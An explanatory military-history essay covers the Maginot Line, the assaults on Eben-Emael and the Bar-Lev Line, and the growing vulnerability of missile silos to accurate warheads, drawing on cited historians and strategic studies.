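American troops fought from part of the old line in January 1945, around the Alsatian villages of Hatten and Rittershoffen. The German 21st Panzer Division, having heard that the works were barely manned, attacked on the 6th and 8th, but artillery fire drove it back both times. On the whole, whether the works held depended on whether they had guns and troops around them. But the Germans mostly attacked the weaker places, so nobody learned how the strongest sectors would have stood up to the panzers in May 1940.

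### Did the line make France complacent?

The most familiar explanation of the defeat is that the French felt safe behind the Maginot Line and neglected everything else. Newspapers did tell civilians that the wall was impregnable, and the government promised in propaganda films that it would protect the country. Vinen, in *Bunker Mentality*, retells a story from the politician Pierre Mendès France about well-meaning Parisian ladies who raised money to plant roses along the line to brighten its bunkers.

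But when the Germans attacked, Gamelin sent his best divisions forward into Belgium, away from the forts and the field defences they had spent the winter digging. The historian Julian Jackson says the charge that the line made the army complacent is unfounded. *Was the Maginot line really such a failure?*, Jeremy Black's review of Passmore's book in The Critic, adds that the army never considered the line invulnerable. The leaders of the Vichy government, which took over after the defeat, did not blame the line, though supporters of Charles de Gaulle, who had argued before the war for mobile armoured forces, did. The most damaging complacency was about the Ardennes, where there were hardly any concrete defences to trust.

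### A plan for Belgium and no reserve

A second explanation is that the line was sound but the plan that went with it was at fault. There were good reasons to advance to the River Dyle in central Belgium. The move would support the Belgians and protect the industries around Lille, and the army expected to find prepared positions along the river. In the winter Gamelin added a dash to Breda in the Netherlands and assigned it to the Seventh Army, which had been his strongest reserve and would otherwise have been free to move against a breakthrough in the centre.

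The troops who reached the Dyle found few of the fortifications they had expected. They still fought well, and at Hannut and Gembloux French armour did about as much damage as it suffered, but it was in the wrong place. France's remaining armoured divisions reached Sedan slowly and piecemeal. France had more tanks than Germany, but most of them were scattered among the infantry. By Ng's count, Germany's armoured divisions had about 2,500 tanks and France's had about 1,000.

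The American historian Robert Doughty traces the slowness to French doctrine. The army had trained for "methodical battle", in which senior commanders set the pace of every advance and artillery fire prepared the way for each step. This suited an army of short-service conscripts and was meant to save lives, but it took time. The forts could delay an attack long enough on the German border, but once the Germans were over the Meuse, the French had to act within hours.

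Historians who agree on these facts still disagree about the plan. Frieser (2013), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, argues that both sides' campaign plans were sound and that France was not bound to lose. He puts more weight on how each side carried out its plan. May blames French intelligence because nobody at headquarters had the job of testing the plan against reports that pointed to the Ardennes. Neither argument justifies sending the Seventh Army to Breda. That army was the reserve, and a plan that depends on predicting where the main attack will come needs a reserve in case the prediction is wrong.

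### Passmore and the quarrel over doctrine

In *The Maginot Line: A New History* (2025), Passmore examines how the army came to have such a plan. He rejects the idea of a single "Maginot mentality" and describes years of conflict over doctrine and strategy. Fortification had a strong lobby inside the army but was never popular with the officer corps as a whole, and many officers regarded service in the forts as second-rate. Passmore argues that the advance into Belgium owed much to a rejection of defensiveness, but that the line's great importance in the army's organisation hampered the advance. France ended up pursuing two strategies at once without enough troops for both.

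This accounts better than the other explanations for why the same high command rushed its best troops forward and kept so many others standing still. It also fits the criticism of the Belgian plan, since it explains where the plan came from. It is less good at explaining why the defeat was so sudden. Armies often go to war with unresolved quarrels, and a French army united behind the Dyle plan could still have lost at Sedan. The speed of the collapse depended more on the German choice of route and on the missing reserve.

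### Did the line free troops or tie them down?

In May 1940 France had 36 divisions on the Maginot Line in Alsace and Lorraine, facing the 19 divisions of Army Group C. RealClearHistory's *Preoccupied at Maginot Line, Allies Missed True German Goal* (2021) counts 41 French divisions, including those backing the line as well as those manning it. Ng describes the 36 as almost half the French army, but France had more than a hundred divisions, so they were nearer a third. Other historians put the field divisions left idle there at a fifth of the army, or about twenty, which is roughly the German number. Even twenty was a lot for a sector where the French had spent billions of francs in order to need fewer troops.

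The forts themselves did not need so many troops. Musée du Génie puts their combined crews at about 45,000 men, roughly the strength of three infantry divisions. Most of the other troops held the ground between and behind the forts. Some of these troops were essential, as became clear in the Saar gap after they left. But Army Group C, with second-rate formations and no tanks, could hardly have broken the strong sectors in May even if far fewer troops had held them. The French did not know how weak it was. They generally overestimated German numbers, and the Germans worked hard to keep them uncertain.

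The line did save troops in one sense, because without it France would have needed even more men in Lorraine, and the Germans might have attacked there too. It also covered the mobilisation of September 1939, as its builders intended. But the high command did not make full use of the troops it freed. Marc Romanych and Martin Rupp, who have written a history of the line, think that the idle divisions might have blunted the German advance from the Ardennes if the French had moved them north. That is plausible only if the divisions had left early, since most of them marched on foot or depended on trains, and the panzers took just a week to get from the Meuse to the sea.

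## Eben-Emael and the Bar-Lev Line, beaten by unexpected techniques

German troops attacked the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael head-on in May 1940, and Egyptian troops did the same to Israel's Bar-Lev Line on the Suez Canal in October 1973. Both armies had studied the defences closely, practised the attack in detail, and found techniques that the builders had not planned for.

### What Eben-Emael guarded

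The Belgian army built the fort at Eben-Emael between 1932 and 1935 beside the Albert Canal, close to the Dutch city of Maastricht. Only a narrow strip of Dutch territory separates Belgium from Germany there. The Belgians expected a German army to cross it and make for the canal bridges at Veldwezelt, Vroenhoven and Kanne.

The Belgians planned to hold the canal only briefly. Infantry would blow up the bridges as the Germans approached, and the fort would shell the crossings while the rest of the army got ready on its main line along the River Dyle. The plan depended on enough warning to bring the outposts back over the canal and set off the charges.

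The fort was well protected against a ground attack. The canal covered one side, while the others had ditches, a six-metre wall, machine guns and anti-tank guns. Its artillery included two 120-millimetre guns that could fire up to about 16 kilometres in any direction. It had four anti-aircraft machine guns, and its roof was a large grass field.

### Seventy men on the roof

In November 1939 the Germans formed a special detachment under Captain Walter Koch to seize the fort and the bridges together. Lieutenant Rudolf Witzig commanded the group assigned to the fort. TracesOfWar's *Battle for Fort Eben-Emael* gives its strength as 87 men in eleven gliders, with two and a half tons of explosives.

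Many years later Witzig described the preparations to William McRaven, a US Navy SEAL officer working on a theory of special operations. According to The Objective Standard (2011), Witzig had aerial photographs and blueprints from a German subcontractor who had helped build the fort, so he knew exactly where the big guns were. His men trained on an airfield laid out like Eben-Emael. Witzig also pressed for practice on real concrete, according to HistoryNet, and the army quietly took his men to the former Czech fortifications in the Sudetenland, the border region Germany had annexed in 1938.

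The Germans chose gliders because the Belgians used sound locators to detect approaching aircraft, and gliders make almost no noise. They wrapped barbed wire round the landing skids so the gliders would stop quickly on the fort's roof.

The men carried another novelty, the hollow charge or shaped charge, a block of explosive with a cavity on the side facing the target. When it goes off, the cavity concentrates the blast into a narrow jet, which penetrates far more steel or concrete than the same weight of ordinary explosive. The largest weighed 50 kilograms and took two men to carry. Soldiers had to place the charges by hand on the armoured domes, or cupolas, that protected the guns, so they were useful only to troops who could get onto the fort.

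The Germans reckoned that surprise would last an hour at most, and allowed ten minutes for destroying the guns that threatened the bridges.

Koch's gliders took off from Cologne at 4:30 a.m. on 10 May. Two of those bound for the fort came down early, including the one carrying Witzig. Dutch anti-aircraft guns fired on the towing aircraft and alerted the defenders. But nine gliders reached the roof with about 70 men, and a sergeant, Helmut Wenzel, took command. The men attacked the guns with their charges, broke into some of the casemates and kept the garrison trapped below.

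The garrison surrendered just over 24 hours after the landing, according to Camilleri's *Assault on Fort Eben-Emael*. Six attackers had died and about twenty had been hurt. About a hundred Belgians had been killed or wounded, and more than a thousand were taken prisoner. Estimates of the garrison's size range from 650 to over 1,200, and the higher ones fit the number of prisoners better.

The Germans cared more about the bridges than about the fort's surrender. Operation Ladbroke's *Eben-Emael* describes how other glider troops seized two of the three bridges before the Belgians could destroy them. The Belgians blew up the third, at Kanne.

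Accounts of the assault differ on how much the new explosive contributed. Operation Ladbroke rates it many times more effective than ordinary charges, but *The Fall of Fort Eben Emael*, a thesis on the battle, concludes that it fell short of expectations and that the gliders gave the Germans the advantage of surprise. Both could be right, since a charge can be far better than earlier ones and still fail against the thickest armour. The rehearsals probably deserve as much credit as the explosive or the gliders, because the men who landed knew what to do even though two gliders and the commanding officer were missing.

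### The sand wall at Suez

Israel captured the Sinai peninsula from Egypt in 1967 and kept troops along the east bank of the Suez Canal. In September 1968 the Egyptians began shelling and raiding them, in what became known as the War of Attrition. The Israelis responded by building a chain of fortified posts, named after their chief of staff, Haim Bar-Lev, and finished the first phase in March 1969.

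The US Army historian Gawrych (1996) describes the Bar-Lev Line's obstacles in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. The Suez Canal was 180 to 220 metres wide, with concrete sides that rose up to three metres above the water. On the Israeli bank, engineers had built a steep sand wall 20 to 25 metres high. Along the top were about thirty strongpoints, seven to ten kilometres apart, with shelters meant to survive 1,000-pound bombs. Tanks could fire down at the water from prepared positions between the strongpoints, and roads let reserves reach any threatened point.

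The Israelis had also laid underwater pipes to pump oil onto the canal and set it alight. Only a couple of the taps seem to have worked, but Egyptian frogmen plugged the outlets with concrete anyway the night before the attack.

Israeli planners calculated that the Egyptians would need 24 to 48 hours to break through the sand and establish a sizeable bridgehead, an area on the far bank that they could hold. Israeli military intelligence had promised about 48 hours' warning. If both estimates held, the reserves would arrive before the Egyptians had many tanks across.

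### Was it meant to stop an attack?

The Israeli generals had argued from the beginning about what the posts were for. Bronfeld (2015), in *Defense*, follows the dispute through the minutes of the general staff. In September 1968 Ariel Sharon proposed leaving the canal bank and building a new line 30 kilometres to the east, beyond the range of Egyptian artillery, with tanks patrolling in front. Bar-Lev and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed this. Dayan disliked the impression a withdrawal would make, but he thought it might be better to abandon the posts in a full-scale war.

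By November Sharon and another general, Israel Tal, had accepted strongpoints for everyday security, such as sheltering observers from shellfire. But they said the posts would be useless against a full-scale crossing, because the posts had too little firepower to stop anyone on the water and a heavy bombardment would wreck them. Tal and Sharon wanted cheap posts with two bunkers each, rather than the four the planners wanted.

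Bar-Lev answered that tanks and aircraft would do most of the defending, and that the posts would help by blocking the six main routes into Sinai. Smaller posts would also save little money, because most of the spending went on roads and other infrastructure. By Bronfeld's figures, the strongpoints accounted for only 12 million of the 52 million Israeli lira spent on the line, and the whole sum would have bought three fighter-bombers. Gawrych gives the cost as $235 million, more than ten times as much. Bronfeld counts only the first phase, and the army spent heavily on the posts again after 1970, but that doesn't seem enough to explain the difference.

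Bar-Lev got his way, and the line continued to serve both purposes. The plan for defending Sinai with regular troops, code-named Dovecote, treated the canal as a "stop line" that the army had to hold under any circumstances. It assigned about 800 infantry to the posts, with some 300 tanks behind them. After the ceasefire of August 1970 the army closed some of the posts but did not rethink the plan. On 6 October 1973 only 460 reservists, with little or no combat experience, manned the sixteen posts still in use. Fewer than thirty men per post might have been enough to keep watch, but their commanders still meant to fight for the water's edge.

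Bronfeld defends the original decision to build the posts, since they had worked well in the war they were built for. He faults the army for holding on to them in the three years after the ceasefire, and compares it to investors who will not sell a falling stock because they paid so much for it. Amnon Reshef, who commanded the forward tank brigade in 1973, is harsher, and later called the plans vague, shallow and impractical.

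### Water, missiles and a limited aim

Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to shake Israel's confidence in its army and draw the United States into negotiations. He did not need to reconquer Sinai to do this. In 1971 he told his commanders, with deliberate exaggeration, that holding even ten centimetres of the Suez Canal's east bank would help. His army therefore only had to cross the canal, dig in and stay.

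The engineers needed seventy gaps wide enough for tanks, and each meant removing 1,500 cubic metres of sand. Explosives and bulldozers were too slow, because in the worst case the first Israeli tanks might arrive within fifteen to thirty minutes. At the end of 1971 a young officer suggested washing the sand away with canal water. The army bought 300 British pumps, and in 1972 it added 150 German pumps that were more powerful. Gawrych gives the time each method needed to open one gap.

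| Method | Hours per gap |
|---|---|
| Sixty men, 600 pounds of explosives and a bulldozer, not under fire | 5–6 |
| Five British pumps | 3 |
| Three British and two German pumps | 2 |

Even with the pumps, the first Egyptian infantry would spend hours on the far bank without tanks. They carried Saggers, Soviet guided missiles that could hit a tank at up to a mile, and RPG-7 rocket launchers for closer range. The planners knew that Israeli tank units had too few infantry, mortars and artillery to suppress the men firing these weapons. The Israelis had built their army around the tanks and aircraft that had won quickly in 1967.

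The Egyptians could not match the Israeli air force either, so they avoided fighting it in the air. Their anti-aircraft missiles on the west bank could reach about 20 kilometres into Sinai. The planners limited the bridgeheads to a depth of 12 to 15 kilometres, which kept the troops under that cover.

The missiles and the best of the bridging equipment were Soviet. In *The Egyptian strategy for the Yom Kippur war*, Asher (2009), who served in Israeli military intelligence for more than forty years, pays particular attention to changes in Soviet military doctrine between the wars of 1967 and 1973. The Soviet connection makes the surprise look less dependent on secret weapons. Gawrych considers it new for a major offensive to rely on both ground-based air defence and infantry with anti-tank missiles.

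### Hiding an army in an exercise

The Egyptians moved their troops up to the canal under cover of annual manoeuvres announced long before. Units marched to the bank to train and then withdrew, leaving some of their men hidden behind Egypt's own sand rampart. On 4 October the government announced that it was demobilising 20,000 soldiers. Egyptian intelligence spread rumours that Sadat was ill and looking for a house in Europe. Platoon commanders learned of the war only six hours before it began.

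The Israelis noticed the activity but explained it away. In May 1973 they had called up some reservists at great expense in response to a similar build-up, and no attack had followed. Their intelligence service also believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had a stronger air force. On 5 October the service's director was shaken to learn that the Soviet Union was evacuating its officials' families from Cairo and Damascus, but he returned to the same reasoning.

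Definite word came at about 4:30 the next morning, from a source who said Egypt and Syria would attack at 6 p.m. that day. They attacked at 2:05 p.m.

### The crossing

About 2,000 Egyptian guns bombarded the posts for 53 minutes. At 2.20 p.m. the first 8,000 men set out in rubber boats, and they were landing ten minutes later. They climbed the sand wall, passed between the strongpoints and lay in wait for Israeli tanks about a kilometre beyond. General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the Israeli front, had ordered his tank crews to start taking up their final positions at 4 p.m.

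Behind the infantry, the pumps opened many of the gaps within two to three hours, as planned. They also turned the sand into mud, a metre deep in places, so the engineers had to lay timber, stone and steel plates over it. In the southern sector the bank contained clay that resisted the water. The northern army had its bridges and ferries working within nine hours, but the southern army took more than sixteen. By the next day all ten heavy bridges were open.

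Israeli pilots tried to destroy the bridges, but the missiles forced them to bomb from a safer distance, and some of the bridges they hit were dummies. The Egyptians could replace a damaged section in about an hour. In the first 27 hours, the Israelis lost thirty aircraft over Sinai and the Syrian front, where they were also trying to stop an invasion.

At dawn on 7 October the Egyptians had about 50,000 men and 400 tanks on the east bank. They had lost 280 men killed, fifteen aircraft and twenty tanks. Their studies had predicted 17,000 casualties in the crossing. The Israeli armoured division in Sinai had started with 291 tanks and had about 100 left by the end of that morning.

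Much of this Israeli loss came from attempts to reach the strongpoints, which were meant to delay the Egyptians. Tank crews had learned in the War of Attrition to rush to any post in trouble. When the men inside radioed for help, the tanks went, and the Egyptians ambushed them on the way. Gonen allowed the posts to evacuate only after about twenty hours, by which time the Egyptians had surrounded them.

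The Israelis counterattacked on 8 October, with little artillery or air support. One battalion lost eighteen of its twenty-five tanks within minutes, and another lost eighteen that afternoon.

The Egyptians did much worse when they went beyond their missile cover. By one Israeli estimate, they sent 1,700 commandos behind the Israeli lines by helicopter, and 1,100 of them were killed, wounded or captured. A larger attack towards the mountain passes failed on 14 October, and the next night Sharon's division crossed the canal to the Egyptian side.

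### What each attacker had to learn

Witzig's men needed to know where each of the fort's guns stood, how strong its armour was and how far they would have to run. Little of that could change before the attack, so a small group could practise the same few minutes repeatedly. To keep the practice secret, the Germans moved their gliders in furniture vans, removed the men's badges and would not let the men leave barracks.

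The Egyptians could see the sand wall from across the canal, so they mainly had to learn how the Israelis would react to a crossing, including how soon tanks would arrive and how little infantry would come with them. They rehearsed with whole divisions, giving every unit and bridge a fixed time and place of arrival. They could not hide exercises of that size, but they held them so regularly that they came to look routine. The Israelis had even seen the water cannon in training, but apparently did not understand what they were for.

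The Belgians at Eben-Emael had assumed that an enemy would arrive on the ground, giving them time to blow up the bridges. They had not anticipated gliders, so they had not protected the grass with stakes and mines, which would have cost very little compared with the fort.

Several Israeli assumptions failed together, and the one about warning probably did the most damage. The estimate of how long it would take to breach the wall was wrong by most of a day, but the Egyptian engineers with hoses would have had a far harder time if tanks had been firing at them from the rampart. The tanks were absent because the warning came late and with the wrong hour, and because Gonen waited even then. Most of the wall was therefore an obstacle that nobody was covering with fire. Surprise does not explain the Israeli failure on 8 October, when the Israelis knew the Egyptians were there and the anti-tank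 missiles still stopped them.

Two retired Israeli officers, Gabi Siboni and Erez Wiener, have recently argued that more sand would not have saved the line. According to Israel National News, they believe Israel became too attached to a static defence while its enemy went on learning. It is hard to dispute that the Egyptians went on learning, but the claim about static defence is less convincing, because the Israelis put 460 men in the posts and relied on tanks and aircraft to win the battle. They had plenty of mobile forces but used them in ways the Egyptians had spent years preparing for.

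## Missile silos against increasingly accurate warheads

A missile silo is a concrete shaft in the ground, closed by a heavy door, that holds one long-range missile ready to fire. Engineers built the first silos around 1960 to protect missiles from nuclear warheads carried by other missiles. Those warheads have since become far more accurate, and silos have not become stronger at the same pace. The first intercontinental missiles usually missed by a kilometre or more, while today about half of the warheads on the best American missiles would land within 100 to 120 metres of the aim point.

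### Why missiles went underground

A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to strike back, so enough of its weapons have to survive the first blow. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this argument in the late 1950s in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. One outdated atomic bomb could destroy many modern bombers and missiles on the ground, so having more weapons than the enemy did not guarantee that a country could strike back.

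Early intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) stood on the surface or in light shelters, where an explosion kilometres away could wreck them. A silo protects its missile mainly against the shock wave. Engineers measure that wave by its overpressure, which is how far it raises the pressure above normal atmospheric pressure, in pounds per square inch (psi). A silo's hardness is the overpressure needed to destroy it.

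*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) describes the blast from a 550-kiloton warhead, a typical Soviet size at the time. The overpressure is 5 psi about five kilometres away, enough to bring down most houses, and 40 psi at 1.4 kilometres. It reaches 2,000 psi, the usual estimate of what an American Minuteman missile silo could withstand, only within about 300 metres. A warhead that misses by a kilometre can therefore still destroy much of a city but would leave a Minuteman silo intact.

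### How to calculate a silo's chances

The lethal radius (LR) is the greatest distance at which a given warhead destroys a given silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads fall. If the errors are random and no direction is more likely than another, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If LR and the CEP are equal, P is 50 percent, by the definition of CEP. If better guidance halves the CEP, LR/CEP becomes 2 and its square 4. The chance of a miss is then 0.5 to the fourth power, or one in sixteen, and P rises to about 94 percent.

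| LR divided by CEP | Chance of destroying the silo |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 79% |
| 2 | 94% |

An attacker could also raise P by using a bigger bomb, but that is far less efficient than improving accuracy. The energy of an explosion spreads through a volume, so the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield (the bomb's explosive power). Doubling the radius takes about eight times the yield, and halving the CEP raises P by the same amount.

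The silo's owner faces the same cube-root relationship, because a warhead's lethal radius shrinks only with the cube root of the silo's hardness. To offset a halving of the CEP, the owner needs a silo about eight times as hard, up from 2,000 psi to 16,000.

Hardening worked for a while. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, considers a moderately accurate American missile a serious threat to a Soviet silo that can withstand 300 psi, but probably not to one hardened to 2,000 psi. By the formula, a warhead with an 80 percent chance of destroying the weaker silo would have about a 37 percent chance of destroying the stronger one.

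### Reliability, second warheads and fratricide

The formula applies only to a warhead that arrives and explodes. Some missiles fail to launch, go off course or carry a warhead that does not work, so planners multiply P by the weapon's reliability. If P is 63 percent and three missiles in four work, the chance of destroying the silo is 47 percent.

An attacker can improve the odds by aiming two warheads at each silo. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying the silo rises from 47 to 72 percent, because it survives only when both fail. Planners would want the two warheads to come from different missiles, so that one failed rocket does not stop both.

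Warheads that arrive close together can destroy each other, which planners call fratricide. The first explosion gives off radiation, heat and blast that can wreck another warhead nearby, so the second has to arrive at least three to five seconds later. An explosion close to the ground also sucks up thousands of tons of dirt, which forms a cloud over the target within six to eight seconds. The larger particles take about twenty minutes to settle. A warhead falls at about six kilometres a second, and at that speed a pebble weighing a few grams would probably destroy it.

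The attacker therefore had a few seconds to land a second warhead, and little chance of landing a third. Waiting for the dust to settle would give the defender time to fire the surviving missiles. A missile leaving its silo climbs slowly at first, so the dust does it little harm. An attacker might keep exploding warheads above the silos to stop the surviving missiles from launching, a tactic called pindown, but this takes even more warheads.

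### The "window of vulnerability"

In the early 1960s, silos were safe mainly because missiles were inaccurate. Bunn and Tsipis's figures, scaled up, give a one-megaton warhead a lethal radius of roughly 700 metres against a 300-psi silo. With a CEP of two kilometres, the warhead had about an 8 percent chance of destroying the silo.

Silos became more vulnerable as guidance improved and missiles began to carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The United States began to deploy such missiles around 1970, and the Soviet Union soon followed. An attacker who fired two single-warhead missiles at each silo used up missiles faster than the victim lost them, but one missile with ten warheads could threaten five silos.

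In the autumn of 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that it gave the SS-19 missile a CEP of about 250 metres. Against a silo with a lethal radius of 300 metres, the formula gives one perfectly reliable warhead a 63 percent chance of destroying the silo, and two an 86 percent chance. On paper, 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly nine in ten of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. American politicians and strategists called this danger the "window of vulnerability", and it became the main argument for a new generation of American missiles.

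With a more realistic reliability of 75 percent, the figure falls to 72 percent, close to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's estimate at the time. Bunn and Tsipis then calculated how much less the attack would achieve if Soviet planners had misjudged something.

| What goes wrong for the attacker | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| CEP is 10 percent larger than in tests | 66% |
| Reliability is 10 percent lower | 67% |
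| Effective yield is 25 percent lower | 66% |
| Silos are 20 percent harder | 68% |
| Fratricide weakens the second wave | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

They thought these margins conservative. Nobody has exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so engineers estimate hardness from theory and from scale models blown up with ordinary explosives. Most Soviet missile tests covered a distance of 6,500 kilometres, although many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000 kilometres.

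The formula also leaves out errors that many warheads share. If a map puts a whole missile field slightly too far south, or the same wind blows across it, every warhead aimed there lands off target in the same direction. Random errors average out over 2,000 warheads, but a shared error does not, and the attacker gets only one try. A shared error under 100 metres would have made little difference in 1983, but nobody could guarantee that it would be that small.

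John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin had raised similar doubts in *Strategic Vulnerability* (1976). They estimated that a warhead crossing a typical dust cloud would hit five to ten particles big enough to destroy it, and thought people had exaggerated the threat to American silos. But they also described how the threat could become real, as the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) point out. The Soviets would need very accurate missiles and a way to retarget them quickly, so that a spare missile could take over the target of one that had failed.

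The Pentagon and its critics could both be right, because the Pentagon was considering the defender's view and its critics the attacker's. A cautious defender assumes that the enemy's weapons will work well, so it may consider its silos vulnerable even when a cautious enemy, which has to assume that its weapons won't work well, considers them too risky to attack.

The two sides also disagreed about what would happen after an attack. The former Pentagon official Paul Nitze argued that if the Soviets destroyed most American ICBMs with a small part of their force, a president would not dare to retaliate, because the Soviets could then destroy American cities with the rest. He thought they might not need to attack, because the expectation that a president would back down would let them blackmail the United States in a crisis. The physicist Richard Garwin, the former national security adviser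 McGeorge Bundy and others replied that no Soviet leader could count on such restraint. Their argument seems stronger, since ICBMs made up only about a quarter of American strategic forces and the president would still have had the submarines.

### Shelters, dense packs and quick decisions

The Pentagon still looked for a safer place to put its new missile, the MX, which carried ten warheads. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 MX missiles secretly among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. An attacker who did not know which shelters were occupied would have to use at least 4,600 warheads to destroy the 200 missiles, which carried 2,000 warheads. The plan would work only if the missiles' locations stayed secret and the Soviets did not build warheads faster than the Americans built shelters. Many people in the two states objected to losing so much land, and President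 Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981.

In 1982 Reagan's officials proposed putting a hundred MX missiles in extremely hard silos only about 550 metres apart, whereas Minuteman silos were on average about eight kilometres apart. Under this plan, called "closely spaced basing" or "dense pack", the first explosions were expected to protect the silos by destroying the warheads arriving behind them, an effect known as fratricide. Nobody had tested fratricide, though, and critics suggested that the Soviets might get round it by exploding many warheads at the same moment. Congress refused to pay for production of the missiles.

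A commission under General Brent Scowcroft largely gave up on the problem in 1983. In Leitenberg's summary, it held that one part of the nuclear force could be vulnerable as long as the other parts were not. The commission recommended putting the MX in existing Minuteman silos, and the Air Force eventually deployed fifty. But putting more warheads in each silo made the silos much better targets. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 77 of 100 MX missiles, which would carry 770 warheads, even if much went wrong. In contrast, a third wave against the Minuteman force would use 1,000 Soviet warheads to destroy only about 250.

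Submarines instead protected their missiles by hiding. In the 1980s those missiles were too inaccurate to threaten silos, so they were mainly for retaliating against cities and other unprotected targets.

The remaining option was to fire the ICBMs before the enemy's warheads landed, which planners call launch on warning or launch under attack. An attacker who expects this cannot count on hitting silos that still hold missiles. But a president has only minutes to decide, based on satellite and radar evidence. In November 1979 a training program simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning computers, and officers took several minutes to establish that the alarm was false. Silos were supposed to spare leaders such decisions, because missiles that could survive an attack did not have to be launched quickly, but waiting became riskier as the enemy's warheads became more accurate.

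### What accuracy had done by 2017

Lieber and Press compared American missiles of 1985 and 2017 against a silo hardened to 3,000 psi. A Minuteman III warhead had a 54 percent chance of destroying it in 1985 and a 74 percent chance in 2017. The improvement came from new guidance, which reportedly cut the CEP from 183 metres to 120. To keep the chance at 54 percent, the silo's owner would have had to harden it to about 10,600 psi.

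The formula reproduces both results if the lethal radius is 233 metres and four in five missiles work. Out of every hundred Minuteman warheads, twenty would have malfunctioned in either year, while the number that missed would have fallen from twenty-six in 1985 to six in 2017. By 2017 malfunctions were the attacker's main problem, and better accuracy could add little more.

The best submarine-launched warhead improved far more, from a 9 percent chance of destroying the same silo to an 80 percent chance. Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of the article, gives the later figure as 90 percent, probably because it assumes a more reliable missile. Submarines can also fire from close range, which gives the defender less warning.

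Lieber and Press think better accuracy has largely solved the fratricide problem too. A warhead that malfunctions usually doesn't explode near the silo, so it raises no dust there. A hit raises a lot of dust, but it also destroys the silo. Only a near miss leaves a dust cloud over an intact silo, and near misses have become rare. An attacker can therefore send a third warhead with much less risk of losing it to the dust.

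In their model, an attack on 200 silos with two 1985 Minuteman warheads per silo leaves 42 silos intact. If the attacker uses the best submarine missiles of 2017, with 90 percent reliability and quick retargeting, no silos are expected to survive. The United States installed retargeting equipment for its ICBMs in the 1990s and for its submarines in the early 2000s, so Steinbruner and Garwin's two conditions now exist on the American side.

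Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller bombs. A large warhead has to explode near the ground to destroy a silo, which spreads radioactive fallout. When Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five hardened sites in North Korea, ten 455-kiloton warheads killed millions of people across the peninsula, mostly through fallout. Twenty guided bombs of 0.3 kilotons destroyed the same sites but produced so little fallout that few people far from the sites died. Such small bombs need a CEP of 10 to 15 metres, so even a 20-metre error in the map would matter. The Carnegie Endowment's *Assessing U.S. Options for the Future of the ICBM Force* predicts that silos will also become more vulnerable to precise non-nuclear weapons.

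### A fuze that corrects a miss

*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) describes how the United States improved a missile without changing its accuracy, by giving its warheads a new fuze, the device that controls when a warhead explodes. The US Navy received the first warheads with the new fuze in 2009.

A warhead can destroy a silo by exploding anywhere within a dome-shaped space above it. The old fuze went off at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path flew over the silo and exploded on the far side. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude when it is 60 to 80 kilometres up and compares it with the planned path. If the warhead is too high, it will land long, so the fuze sets it off earlier, while it is passing through the dome. The Navy can also aim slightly beyond the silo, so that warheads which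 would have fallen short also pass over the silo.

Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the fuze raises a 100-kiloton warhead's chance of destroying a silo hardened to 10,000 psi from about 50 percent to 86 percent, about the same as sending three of the old warheads. Against a silo hardened to 2,000 psi, the chance with the fuze is 99 percent. The share of warheads on American submarines that could destroy hardened targets rose from about a fifth to all of them in the decade to 2017. The government agency responsible for the warhead would not comment on these claims, according to Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities*, but Pentagon budget documents had mentioned an "efficient hard target kill capability".

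Kristensen and colleagues conclude that 272 of these warheads, two for each silo, could eliminate essentially all of Russia's 136 silo-based missiles. This slightly overstates the result because their percentages leave out malfunctions. If one warhead in ten fails and every silo can withstand 10,000 psi, about seven missiles would survive. Some Russian missiles carry up to ten warheads each. Retargeting could reduce the number of survivors, while an early Russian launch could make the attack pointless. Kristensen and colleagues worry most about such a launch because Russia had at most fifteen minutes' warning at the time, compared with about thirty for the United States.

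American silos would do better against a Russian attack. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* reports a model of four such attacks in which every Russian missile works perfectly and no Russian warhead destroys another. The smallest attack leaves about 205 of the 400 American ICBMs, and the largest leaves about 102. About 1,000 more American warheads would remain on submarines. The results depend on each side's missiles. Lieber and Press treat their figures more as evidence of a trend than as a forecast of any particular attack. The trend is bad for silos, which cannot move once an enemy has found them.

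### New silos in old places

The United States is nevertheless replacing all its silos. The Sentinel missile is due to take over from the Minuteman III, which entered service in 1970. The Air Force first expected the programme to cost about $77.7 billion, but by January 2024 it was on course to cost $160 billion. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) attributes most of the increase to the silos and launch centres. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the old silos, but decided in 2025 that building new ones would be cheaper.

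The Air Force now plans to build 450 new silos, one for each old one. Most will stand on existing sites, but *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reported in October that the service may buy land for up to 120 of them. Workers have begun dismantling parts of the Minuteman system, and the first Sentinel test flights are due in 2027. The Pentagon expects to finish restructuring the programme and make a new decision on full development by the end of 2026, and to have the first missiles ready in the early 2030s.

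China has gone from about 20 silos to more than 300. In 2021 researchers using commercial satellite pictures found three large fields under construction in the country's northern deserts. The US Defense Department reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of these silos with missiles. An attacker could not easily tell which ones, and so would have to treat all of them as occupied. That gives China some of the benefit Carter wanted from his shelters.

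### Silos as absorbers of warheads

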